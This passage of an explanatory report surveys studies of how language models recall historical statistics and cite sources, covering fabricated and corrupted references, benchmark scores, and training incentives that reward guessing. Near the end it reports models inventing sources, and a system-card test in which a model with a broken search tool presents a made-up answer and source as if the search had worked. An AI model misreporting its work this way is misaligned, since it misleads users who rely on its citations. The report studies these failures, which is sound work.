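GPT-5, released in 2025, did far better than GPT-4o, scoring 76 per cent even though some questions covered facts from after its training data ended. In a version of the test that asked for predictions as of a past date, it was right 83 per cent of the time up to September 2024 and 39 per cent afterwards. These scores are probably higher than the share of figures the same models would get exactly right in a table, because the test offered four values to choose from, and a vague memory may be enough to pick the nearest one.

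GPT-5 marked about 45 per cent of the harder facts as known, but it got far more of them right. The two percentages in its row are not quite comparable, because the share marked as known covers all 2,226 facts and the share answered correctly covers only the harder ones. When GPT-5 marked a value as known, its answer was nearly always correct. Marking a value as unknown was much less informative, since most of those answers were also right. For the two small Qwen models, marking a value as known was almost no guide to whether the answer was correct.

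A reader could therefore ask a strong model which of its figures are uncertain and check those first. This could save time, but it wouldn't replace opening the source. It might also work less well outside this test, which covers only one country since 1999.

### Periods with thin records

All these experiments concern the modern United States, where official figures exist for nearly every period. For much of history there was no statistical office, and sometimes nobody counted, but a model can still produce figures for those periods.

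*Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Scalable Historical Data Annotation* (2024) tested this with two datasets, Seshat and Chronos, in which researchers recorded features of past societies. Three models, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, generated similar data for Turkey, Japan and Ecuador. The data covered population, territory, money, writing, infrastructure and government, mostly as levels on a scale. On the Chronos scale for money, for example, coinage is level three and paper money is level four. The prompt allowed the models to leave a value empty.

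The experiment compared the results with the human data on coverage and correlation. *Coverage* is the share of the human dataset that the generated rows matched by date. *Correlation* measures how closely two series rise and fall together, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o reached the highest correlation, 0.902 on Chronos, but its coverage was only 0.345. Gemini covered up to 0.690 of Seshat with web search and 0.250 without it.

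Even a correlation of 0.9 is a poor guide to whether a figure is right. If a model doubled every population, the correlation would still be 1. Most of these scales also rise over the centuries, as states grow and adopt coins, roads and written laws, so any series that rises over time will correlate fairly well with them.

The reference data for Ecuador begin in 1500 CE, but the models produced rows for much earlier dates. GPT-4o started in 5000 BC with general remarks about early hunter-gatherers. Gemini started in 9000 BC with a warning that evidence was lacking. Llama started in 9800 BC and used data from neighbouring cultures. Nobody could score these rows, because the human dataset had nothing to compare them with.

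The models also differed when asked to give a population or territory as a number. Gemini left these values empty, GPT-4o gave them only for recent societies, and Llama always gave an estimate. Someone who judged the three tables by how complete they looked would prefer Llama's, although its extra numbers may have been the least supported. Web search didn't prevent errors. Gemini placed Japan's Edo period, which ended in 1868, in both 1700 and 1900, and gave the wrong type of government for 1900.

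Hauser, Kondor and colleagues ran a larger test about traits instead of numbers. In *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, they turned about 36,000 Seshat entries into multiple-choice questions for seven models from 2023 and 2024. For example, a model might have to say whether a certain kingdom had writing by choosing "present", "absent", "inferred present" or "inferred absent", where "inferred" means that historians have only indirect evidence.

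The main score, balanced accuracy, is the average of a model's success rates on the four kinds of answer. The models scored between 33.6 and 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. When the only choices were "present" and "absent", they scored 58 to 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Plain accuracy gives higher scores, 39 to 53 per cent for the same seven models on Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page, but it is misleading here because "present" is the right answer to 47 per cent of the questions. A program that always answered "present" would have beaten two of the models.

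The models did better on early societies than on recent ones, the reverse of the pattern in the Federal Reserve study. GPT-4-Turbo scored 55.3 per cent for 8000 to 6000 BC and 38.7 per cent for the years after 1500. The two findings are compatible because the tasks are so different. General knowledge is enough to work out that a village in 7000 BC had no law courts, but not to supply the village's population. The higher scores for early societies therefore don't show that models remember ancient statistics well. The HiST-LLM results also suggest that accuracy varies by region, with GPT-4-Turbo scoring 49.2 per cent for Latin America, 42.6 for sub-Saharan Africa and 38 for Oceania.

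### American and Chinese models

The country where a model was developed might also affect the historical figures it gives. In *Monitoring Historical Cultural Hacking in Large Language Models*, Celli and Samal asked three American and three Chinese models about Iran, the United States, China, Russia and France at 50-year intervals from 1600 to 2000. The models placed each country's population and territory in numbered size bands.

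The correlation with real populations ranged from 0.505 for DeepSeek R1 to 0.961 for Qwen2, both Chinese models. For territory, it ranged from 0.306 for the American model Llama 3.1 to 0.895 for Qwen2. Large errors in individual estimates can still occur with a high correlation. In the paper's sample rows, Qwen2 put the American colonies of 1650 in the band for 100 to 1,000 people, although historians usually estimate around 50,000 colonists. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave France in 1950 a population of 100 to 500 million, when it was about 42 million. The bands are also very wide. One, from 1 million to 100 million, includes the population of France at every date in the test.

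The Chinese models put a state or dynasty in the wrong period in 24 rows, and the American models did so in 5. One of these rows had the Qing dynasty ruling China in 1600, more than 40 years too early. But one small model, Yi-1.5, produced 21 of the 24 errors. One of the American models was a modified version of DeepSeek R1, and the researchers ran each model only once. The comparison therefore gives little reason to choose a model by its country of origin.

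### Errors that distort trends

People often want historical statistics to compare periods. A model's random errors partly cancel out in the average of a long series, but if the model tends to be too low in one period and too high in another, the figures will show a false trend or hide a real one.

In the Federal Reserve study, for example, Claude's answers for growth in industrial production were on average 3.95 points too low in the 1950s and 0.82 points too high in the 2010s. Comparing the two decades using the model's numbers would therefore understate the slowdown between them by almost 5 points. Averaging the quarters wouldn't fix this, because the errors within each decade tend to be in the same direction.

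In *Who Warmed the Archives?*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) looked for such a pattern in six models from 2025 and 2026. The models estimated values from texts rather than recalling them from memory. They read 702 quotations about the weather, mostly from German chronicles and newspapers between 1500 and 2000, and rated the month's temperature from −3 (very cold) to +3 (very warm). The researchers compared these ratings with an index by climate historians.

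All six models rated quotations as warmer, relative to the index, the more recent the quotations were. Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings were on average 0.33 points too cold for the sixteenth century and 1.01 points too warm for 1900 to 1949, so they would have shown a rise of 1.3 points on a seven-point scale even if the two periods had been equally warm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the weakest trend and was slightly too cold overall.

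The researchers then removed explicit years and phrases such as "Anno Domini" from the quotations and repeated the test with four of the models. The trend hardly changed. The researchers think the models apply a present-day assumption about warmth to texts of any date. That explanation is uncertain, because old spelling and style can still reveal a text's age. The researchers also selected the quotations from before and after 1900 in different ways. The trend accounts for only 1 to 5 per cent of the variation in the models' errors, so most of the error in any single rating has other causes. Such a small bias matters most in comparisons between centuries, because averaging many ratings removes the random errors but leaves the bias.

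Here too, the correlation did not reflect the size of the errors. Gemini's ratings for the twentieth century and those of a simple word-counting program both correlated with the index at about 0.32, but Gemini was off by 1.72 points on average and the program by 0.90.

### Checking by hand

The team behind Seshat has also used models to collect new data. In *Persuasively Wrong*, Zsambok (2026) explains that models are attractive because gathering such data from scattered and incomplete reports takes years and a large group of research assistants. Collaborators at the University of Hong Kong hired more than 100 assistants for a database on Chinese archaeology, but the Seshat team could not afford to do the same.

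The team had models collect data on assassinations, civil wars, rural uprisings and similar events in 571 past states and societies, from the 31st century BC to the present century. Reddish (2026) writes in *The Feverish Library* that the aim was to identify periods of crisis. Holder (2026), in *Unravelling Hallucinations*, describes the work people then had to do to check the output.

The public parts of these blog posts give no error rate, so they can't be compared with the experiments above. They do show that verifying the data brings back the work the team had hoped to avoid, because an assistant has to search scattered reports by hand to check whether an uprising took place.

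## How models write references from memory

A model that fills in a table of historical statistics often has to fill in the sources too. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show what can happen when it does so without searching. They asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002. A DeepSeek model gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", from Harvard in 2005. A Llama model gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", from MIT in 2007. All three titles were wrong, as were the years, since Kalai finished the dissertation in 2001.

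All three answers look like dissertations in Kalai's field, because the form of a reference is easy to learn. Training data contain an enormous number of references, and nearly all list an author, a year, a title, and a journal or publisher in much the same order. Each subject also has its usual words and frequent authors. A model can combine these into a new reference just as it can write a grammatical sentence that nobody has written before. *GhostCite* describes a published paper that cited an article by "Alex Brown and James Wilson" in the "Journal of Software Engineering". The researchers searched the major databases and found no such article.

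The details of a reference are much harder to learn than its form because they usually can't be worked out from other references. Kalai and colleagues contrast spelling, which follows patterns, with birthdays, which don't. Titles, years and page numbers are mostly like birthdays. A model can get them right only if that particular work appeared in its training data often enough for the model to learn them. Otherwise, it can still write a reference in the right form.

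Many sources for historical statistics belong to a series. A model trained on several volumes of the *Statistical Abstract of the United States* can add another year to the title and will usually name a real book. If it does the same with the Irish census, it may cite a "Census of Ireland, 1845", which doesn't exist because Ireland took no census that year.

A model writing references from memory can produce a *fabricated reference*, which refers to a work that does not exist, or a *corrupted reference*, which refers to a real work but has the wrong author, year, title or other detail.

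### Invalid references from 13 models

The largest measurement comes from *GhostCite*, which asked 13 models, most of them from 2025, for 10, 20 or 30 references at a time in 40 fields of computer science. This produced about 332,000 usable references. Software looked for each title in catalogues and on the web, and counted a reference as invalid if it found no title at least 90 per cent similar. By this measure, 50.3 per cent were invalid.

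| Model | Invalid references |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 23.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 41.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.8% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.5% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 71.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 78.6% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.0% |
| Phi-4 | 87.5% |
| Hunyuan A13B | 94.9% |

The researchers treat invalid references as fabricated. They checked 400 of them by hand and agreed with the software on 392. But the software compared only titles, so it counted a reference with a real title and the wrong author as valid. The table therefore misses many corrupted references, and the share with at least one error must be higher than the table shows.

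A model's average rate of invalid references does little to predict its rate in a particular field. Claude Sonnet 4 had one of the lowest rates overall, but 97.2 per cent of its references on digital libraries were invalid. DeepSeek's rate was 2.6 per cent in computer vision and 52.5 per cent in its worst field. Averaged over all the models, the rate ranged from 28.8 per cent for research on language processing to 80.2 per cent for digital libraries. All of Grok's references on artificial intelligence were invalid, and the researchers found that most of them combined pieces of the example papers in the prompt.

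The publication year also made a large difference. Of the references that the models dated to 2000, 27.6 per cent were invalid, compared with 98.8 per cent of those dated to 2025. The high rate for 2025 is unsurprising because the models' training data contained few or no papers from that year. The low rate for 2000 is weak evidence that references for old statistics will be valid. Computer science papers from 2000 that people still discuss are usually famous, so their titles appear many times in the training data, unlike the title of a provincial yearbook from 1900.

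When the researchers repeated a request, real references were more likely than invented ones to turn up again. The references that recurred most often were to very well-known papers.

Allowing the models to search online had no consistent effect, but the experiment is a weak test of retrieval. The researchers switched on search and step-by-step reasoning together, so they could not separate their effects, and a model with access to a search tool doesn't always use it.

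### How model size and topic affect references

The differences between fields suggest that models write better references on subjects that people have written more about. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly and found a formula that links the quality of references to the size of the model and of the literature on the topic.

They chose 24 topics in six subject areas, with broad and narrow topics in each. In education, for example, the topics ranged from "education", with 5.9 million scholarly works in the catalogue OpenAlex, to "school dropout prevention in rural areas", with 32. They asked 38 models for ten references on each topic and told them to return only the list. The models produced 8,913 of the 9,120 references requested. The only refusal came from GPT-5 Nano, on biometric voter registration.

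An automatic checker then compared each reference with online catalogues. The first author co-founded the company that runs the checker, so the other four authors compared its results with those of human reviewers. In that comparison, the checker missed some real papers but accepted no fabricated ones.

The study scored each reference in two steps. The *authenticity* score is a weighted average over the details the reference gives. The title and the identifier (a permanent code such as a DOI) have a weight of 0.25 each, the authors 0.20, and the year and the journal 0.15 each. A correct detail counts as +1, a wrong one as −1, and one the checker could not confirm as 0. Partial matches fall in between. If the total is negative, the score is 0.

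Suppose a model gives the right title, authors and journal but the wrong year, and no identifier. The score is

(0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15) / (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 0.60

Another language model scored each work 1, 0.5 or 0 for relevance to the topic. The *quality* of a reference is its authenticity multiplied by its relevance, so a fully authentic reference to a paper on the wrong subject has a quality of 0.

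The formula is

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the model's parameter count in billions, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters and a topic with 1,200,000 works, about as many as OpenAlex lists for climate change. The sum in the brackets is

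2.73 + 2.80 − 5.19 = 0.34

which gives a quality of about 0.58. For the rural dropout topic, with 32 works, the sum is

2.73 + 0.69 − 5.19 = −1.77

and the quality falls to about 0.15. The same model, answering the same kind of question, would do fairly well on one topic and badly on the other, and nothing in the format of its references would show the difference.

The formula also gives how many works a topic needs for a model to reach a quality of 0.5. This is roughly 200,000 for a model with 70 billion parameters and about 800 for one with 405 billion. A model with 8 billion parameters would need far more works than any topic in the study has.

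Smith and colleagues fitted the formula to 384 model-topic pairs, using 16 models from four families. All 16 are *dense* models, which use all their parameters for every token. The formula explains about 60 per cent of the variation in quality. Model size alone explains 42 per cent, and the number of works explains another 18.

Much of the rest seems to depend on how developers train a model. The 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 had an average quality of 0.61 and 0.45 respectively, so someone who knows only a model's size can't precisely predict the quality of its references. Developers of the leading commercial models don't publish even the size.

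### Why rare works are harder to recall

The shape of the formula comes from a theory about how networks store facts. A model has to store more facts than it has independent dimensions, so the facts overlap. When the model recalls one, the others interfere. Two random directions in a space of N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N, so four times as many dimensions would halve the interference. A fact that appears often in the training data also leaves a stronger signal. According to the theory, the model recalls a fact when its signal is stronger than the interference, which would explain why both model size and frequency help.

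Smith and colleagues say this theory inspired their formula, but they did not derive the formula from it, and other theories could lead to a similar curve. They also tested whether small models recall only very famous papers and larger models add less famous ones, as they should if frequency matters. The real papers named by the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The same pattern held across the ten models with enough real references to compare.

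This supports the theory but doesn't prove that frequency causes better recall. The researchers had no access to any model's training data, so they used the number of scholarly works as a stand-in. Larger models also tend to have more and better training data, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Testing whether frequency is the cause would require training models on texts that mention some works more often than others.

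### From templates to mostly correct references

The curve has a floor, a steep middle and a ceiling, and the references look different in each.

The weakest models reuse names and titles as if filling in a template. Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters produced 215 references, and the checker could confirm only 22. Eight of its nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* (1971), with different years. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters used only 62 first-author surnames across 236 references, and an author called Smith appeared in all 24 topics.

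Many references name a real paper but get the year, the journal or a co-author wrong. For the smallest Llama 3.1 model, the checker fully confirmed 30 per cent of references and could not confirm 42 per cent. The remaining 28 per cent were partly right or needed a human to decide. For the version with 405 billion parameters, the corresponding figures were 72, 13 and 15 per cent.

A corrupted reference can be hard to tell from a fabricated one that happens to resemble a real paper. If a model gives a real author and a title close to one of that author's papers, it may be reproducing the real reference with errors or just putting together likely words. Smith and colleagues give this ambiguity as one reason their scores vary so much in the middle of the curve.

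Near the ceiling, most references are right. The table shows average scores for a selection of the 38 models.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Authenticity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 8 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | not published | 0.88 | 0.76 |
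| GPT-5 | not published | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not published | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,600 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest for authenticity and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored highest for quality. A real paper cited with the wrong year also lowers the average, so these scores are not percentages of real references.

Even DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had the best average quality, scored only 0.43 on rural school dropout, compared with 0.90 on climate change. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since the study, and these may do better on both topics.

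The study tested three sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning switched on and off, and reasoning did not consistently improve their references. It raised the quality of the smallest model's references from 0.05 to 0.11, but the two larger models did slightly worse with it. This makes sense if the problem is a missing fact, because a model can work out the sum of two numbers by reasoning but can't work out the year a book was published.

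GPT-5 did far better here than in *GhostCite*, where half of its references were invalid. The two studies used different subjects, prompts and scoring, and it isn't clear which difference matters most. The gap is a good reason not to quote either result as GPT-5's general error rate for references.

### References for historical statistics

None of these studies asked for the source of a historical statistic. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only references and that nobody knows whether the formula holds for other kinds of fact, including numbers. They also tested only English, with one prompt. Their result is therefore not direct evidence about the accuracy of a figure for the Portuguese wheat harvest, and it is only a rough guide to the reference beside it.

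Naming the source of one particular number is also harder than the task in the study. There, a model could list any ten works on a topic, and it probably listed the ones it could recall best. If only one old report contains the number, the model has to recall that report. The study's scores therefore probably overstate how well models can source historical statistics, at least for obscure figures.

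Official statistics have few publishers and regular titles, so a model may be more likely to name a real work when it cites "Census of India, 1901" than when it cites a journal article with four authors. No study cited in this report has measured this. A model also needs less knowledge to produce a correct title of this kind, so the title is weaker evidence that the table itself was in the training data.

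### Why a model gives a wrong source instead of none

When a model does not know a source, it often fills the cell instead of leaving it blank. Kalai and colleagues explain why in two parts, one about the initial stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and one about the later stages.

They begin with a simpler task than writing. Imagine a list of statements, half of them true and half of them false statements picked at random. A program has to label each one as valid or as an error. Any language model can serve as this program: it labels a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

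error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in labelling − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of possible errors, so V/E is tiny when there are many ways to be wrong. The last term, δ, measures how much the model's probabilities differ from the training text in one respect, and it is usually small after this stage of training.

Birthdays show how the formula works. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is about 0.003. A model that has no information about anyone's birthday can only label statements by chance, so it gets half of them wrong. Its error rate in writing is then at least 2 × 0.5 − 0.003, or about 99.7 per cent, the same as picking dates at random. A model that mislabels 10 per cent of the statements would be wrong in writing at least 19.7 per cent of the time, if δ is negligible. A title can be wrong in even more ways than a birthday.

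A related result is that if 20 per cent of birthdays appear exactly once in the pretraining data, a model should be wrong about at least 20 per cent of birthdays just after pretraining. Many references to old statistical reports must be about as rare in the data.

The result holds even if the training data contain no mistakes, so cleaner data alone would not solve the problem. But a model doesn't have to invent anything. According to the paper, a program that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it poorly imitates the text it was trained on, and imitation is the goal at this stage.

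The later stages of training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a one in ten chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it leaves the other 40 blank, but if it guesses, it scores 64 and makes 36 false statements on average. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will end up with models that guess.

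Deducting one point for each wrong answer would reverse this. The guessing model would score 64 − 36 = 28, far below the 60 points of the model that leaves blanks when it doesn't know. Guessing would raise a model's expected score only when it had a better than even chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the marking of the main tests that developers compete on. They think adding a few more tests for invented facts would make little difference.

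Human ratings can also encourage models to invent references. Developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters tend to prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A plausible invention can then get a higher rating than an admission of ignorance. Raters probably favour a table with a source in every row for the same reason, unless they look the sources up.

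Some researchers see the problem as more basic than incentives. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid false answers on every possible input. The proof doesn't establish much about how often a model must be wrong on the questions people ask, and it doesn't rule out a model declining to name a source. The same summary cites evidence that larger models can judge their own answers reasonably well on some kinds of question, as GPT-5 did with American economic statistics. A strong model may therefore have some information about which of its sources are doubtful, even when it presents them all the same way.

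### How often current models guess

If training can encourage guessing, it should also be able to reduce it. The firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a test of factual recall in fields that include law, health, business, and the humanities and social sciences. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) reports what it calls a hallucination rate:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

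The rate is the share of questions that the model answered wrongly rather than declining to answer, out of all the questions it didn't get right.

In autumn 2026 the rates differed widely between developers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, at 59 and 55 per cent.

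A rate of 50 per cent does not mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. The firm also publishes a net score that reflects both right and wrong answers, from which we can estimate how the model did on 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |

Claude Opus 5.5 answered more questions correctly than either Gemini model, but about one in five of its full answers was wrong, compared with about one in 14 for Gemini 4 Carbon. A reader who plans to check every answer might prefer Claude's because more of them are right, but Gemini 4 Carbon's would be safer for a reader who can't check them. The questions are deliberately hard, so none of these models would be wrong this often about well-known facts.

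The rate can also change quickly within one company. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92 to 51 per cent, with only a modest gain in accuracy. Artificial Analysis revised its questions in October, but GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same on the new version. Two months later, the rate was back up to 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

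These results fit the argument that guessing depends on training, but they also qualify it. Google's developers faced the same public tests as everyone else, and in late October Gemini 4 Carbon led the firm's overall ranking despite its low rate. That ranking includes the recall test, which penalises wrong answers, so it rewards guessing less than the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise. Even so, a developer can evidently build a leading model that often declines to answer.

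The test requires models to give facts, not references, so a model's rate of inventing sources could be higher or lower than its error rate on the test. A model may also behave differently when a user asks for a complete table.

### When the user insists on a source

The wording of a request can make invented references more likely. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot write 36 academic documents under different instructions. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had higher rates of invalid or inconsistent references. Without such requirements, the systems more often made unsupported claims.

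The study is small, with an average of nine documents per system, but its result makes sense. A model that must supply a reference for every claim can't limit itself to works it can cite accurately. The result also shows that dropping the requirement leaves the reader with fewer false references but more claims with no reference to check.

A request for a table with a source in every row imposes a strict requirement of this kind. The user could instead tell the model to leave the source blank if it doesn't know one. This makes it acceptable not to guess, but the model may still do so. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The low rates for the Gemini 4 models suggest that some newer models are better at declining to answer.

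When a search fails, a model may also write an answer and a source from memory as if the search had worked, instead of reporting the failure. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, lists a test with a broken search tool under deceptive interactions with users. A source written after a failed search is especially misleading because a reader who knows the chatbot can search has reason to think it found the source online.

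## Real sources that do not support the figure

Searching for a title will usually expose an invented report, but it won't help when a real report covers the right subject and doesn't contain the figure. Suppose a model gives Mali's unemployment rate as 9 per cent and names the World Bank as the source. The World Bank publishes unemployment rates for most countries, and a careful researcher might well look there. If its table has a different number for Mali, the citation doesn't support the figure, and readers will discover this only by opening the table.

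A model can easily cite a real source that does not support its figure. The World Bank, for example, is a plausible source for thousands of figures, but the model has to learn each of those figures separately.

### World Bank figures from 20 models

*WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) tested how well 20 models released in 2023, including GPT-4, Gemini and several versions of Llama 2, recall such figures. The 2,225 questions came from 11 World Bank series, including population, GDP, unemployment, maternal deaths, access to electricity and women's share of seats in parliament. Each series covers about 200 countries.

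The researchers instructed the model to reply with only a number and included an example about Switzerland in the prompt. The prompt didn't specify a year, so they compared each reply with the average of the World Bank's values for 2020 to 2022. Software extracted a number from 88.9 per cent of the replies.

The researchers measured the error of each answer as

error = |a − b| / max(a, b)

where a is the model's number and b is the World Bank's. If unemployment is 5 per cent and the model answers 8, the error is (8 − 5)/8 = 0.375. An ordinary percentage error would divide by the true value and give 60 per cent. Dividing by the larger number keeps every error between 0 and 1, so an answer that is a thousand times too large can't dominate the average.

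The best model had an average error of 0.19, and most had errors close to 0.4. Accuracy depended heavily on the statistic. One model's average error for population was only 0.036, but the average across all models was above 0.3 for nine of the 11 series.

The models did worst on poor countries. The average error was 0.316 for North America and 0.461 for sub-Saharan Africa. The 15 countries with the smallest errors all had high incomes, and the 15 with the largest all had low incomes. The size of a country's population or economy explained little of the difference. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on less data about poorer countries, but they did not test this.

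In a further test, the question included a year. Errors were 0.02 to 0.04 larger for 2016 than for 2021 in every region except North America. That fits the idea that older figures are harder to recall, but five years is a short interval for historical statistics.

### Answers that named the World Bank

The prompt asked for only a number, but 650 replies also mentioned the World Bank. Those replies had an average error of 0.465. Moayeri and colleagues found that answers with an apparent citation were no more accurate than answers without one.

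For a single answer, an error of 0.465 means that the larger of the two numbers is nearly twice the smaller. An average error of 0.465 can include many good answers, but because no error is larger than 1, at least 40 per cent of the answers must have had errors above 0.1.

A few of the large errors come from the software, which misread about 6 per cent of the high-error replies the researchers checked by hand. The choice of years also matters, because many of the statistics change from year to year. Using a single year instead of the three-year average changed the reference values by an average of 0.056 on the same scale, and by about 0.10 for women in parliament, the most variable series. Neither problem comes close to explaining the whole error.

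By Bayes' rule, such citations give no reason to trust a figure more. But the 650 replies are only about 1.5 per cent of the total, and all came from models that had not followed an instruction. If weaker models failed to follow it more often, their poor recall could hide some benefit of citing. A cleaner test would compare the same model's answers to the same questions with and without citations.

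### The wrong year, size or place

In one example from Moayeri and colleagues, a model cited the World Bank for a particular year, but its number had an error of 0.383 against that year's value and only 0.04 against the following year's. The model may have reproduced a real value with the wrong year attached. The match could also be a coincidence, because the researchers compared each example with the World Bank's values for the past ten years and reported the closest one, so a wrong number had ten chances to fall near a real one.

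Another answer was wrong by almost exactly a factor of ten, which gives an error of about 0.9. Two numbers can differ by very few tokens but greatly in value. For example, moving a decimal point turns 4.1 per cent into 41 per cent, and a reader looking for familiar digits may miss the change.

WorldBench's error rates don't describe a current chatbot, because all 20 models are now old and GPT-5's results on American data suggest that newer ones recall statistics much better. But newer models still make some of the same kinds of mistake. *Right Number, Wrong State?* (2026) tested a Claude model and a GPT model on the income limits that American states set for public health coverage. The models were right in 48 to 68 per cent of their answers about pregnant women and infants, but only 21 to 28 per cent about parents.

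Many of the wrong answers about parents were limits from earlier years. Across all the questions, 12.7 per cent of Claude's answers and 19.9 per cent of GPT's were wrong but matched a different state's limit. Asked about infants in New Mexico, GPT gave New York's limit of 405 per cent. For pregnant women in Louisiana, it gave 259 per cent, which is one version of Maryland's limit.

A wrong number can match another state's limit by chance, so the study counted these answers under four rules. The strictest rule leaves out any number that also appears in the rows for the state in question.

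A model that gives New York's limit, 405, for New Mexico may well cite the right data book. A reader who searches the book for "405" will find it, but in New York's row.

### What retrieval changes

WorldBench includes one direct test of whether web search helps, using a model from the company Cohere. The model's average error was 0.416 from memory and 0.231 with search. The gap between the income groups with the largest and smallest errors fell from 0.15 to 0.02, so search helped most for the groups where the model had been least accurate. The remaining error is about four times the 0.056 that the choice of years might explain.

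A model can also find the right page and still give the wrong number. The Market Research Society in Britain published a trial in which several AI search tools were asked a question about British statistics. The right page from the Office for National Statistics was often among the references, but most of the tools gave a wrong number or no answer. Copilot and Gemini each got everything right once but got it wrong in another run or on another site. According to Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial*, Jaan Nellis and Peter Furness designed the trial around one query, so we can't tell from it how common this problem is.

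Giving the model the right document may not be enough either. Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026), in *StatGPT*, tested this for the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They asked ChatGPT for the yearly growth rates of the G7, a group of seven large rich economies, from 2018 to 2025, using the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. Conversable Economist's *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics* (2026), a blog post about the paper, gives the results.

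| Set-up | Number of prompts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| Each in a new conversation | 10 | 17% |
| Repeated in one conversation, with the report loaded | 5 | 14% |

These percentages probably refer to individual numbers, and a complete table has 56 of them. They can't refer to whole tables, because five tables could only give multiples of 20 per cent.

Surprisingly, the score was lowest when ChatGPT had the report. The report is long, and its tables may lose their layout when software converts them to plain text. All five prompts were also in the same conversation, so an early mistake could have affected every later table. The result shows that a user can name a source, supply it and still get numbers that aren't in it, but there were too few prompts to show that loading a document makes answers worse.

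Some of the wrong numbers may have come from earlier issues of the report, since the IMF revises its growth rates.

Models can also add details that aren't in a document. *Social determinants of health and periodontal disease in U.S. adults* compares two 2026 models' summaries of medical articles with a review by people. On average, the study scored 14 per cent of ChatGPT-5.5's content and 12 per cent of Gemini-3.5's as unsupported by the articles. Much of this was limitations and ideas for future research that the articles did not mention. A model can easily make up a plausible limitation for almost any medical study, so the rate may be lower for numbers in a table.

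Tebrake and colleagues want figures to come from a statistical agency's database instead of the model. In their system, also called StatGPT, the model turns a question into a structured query, and the database returns the published figure. This should prevent the model from altering the number. But the query could still specify the wrong country or the wrong definition of unemployment. The database would then return an official number for a different question, and a reader would need to see the query to notice.

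### How four words can move a citation

A model post-rationalises a citation when it answers from memory and then adds a document as the source. Wallat and colleagues suggested that it might choose the document in a shallow way, for example by matching words. In their experiments, up to 57 per cent of citations were post-rationalised, but the highest rates came from a set-up designed to provoke this behaviour.

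Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a better control. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, five passages and a question, and told it to end every sentence with exactly one citation. The test then had three steps:

1. They copied four consecutive words from a sentence in the answer, choosing the four with the most characters.
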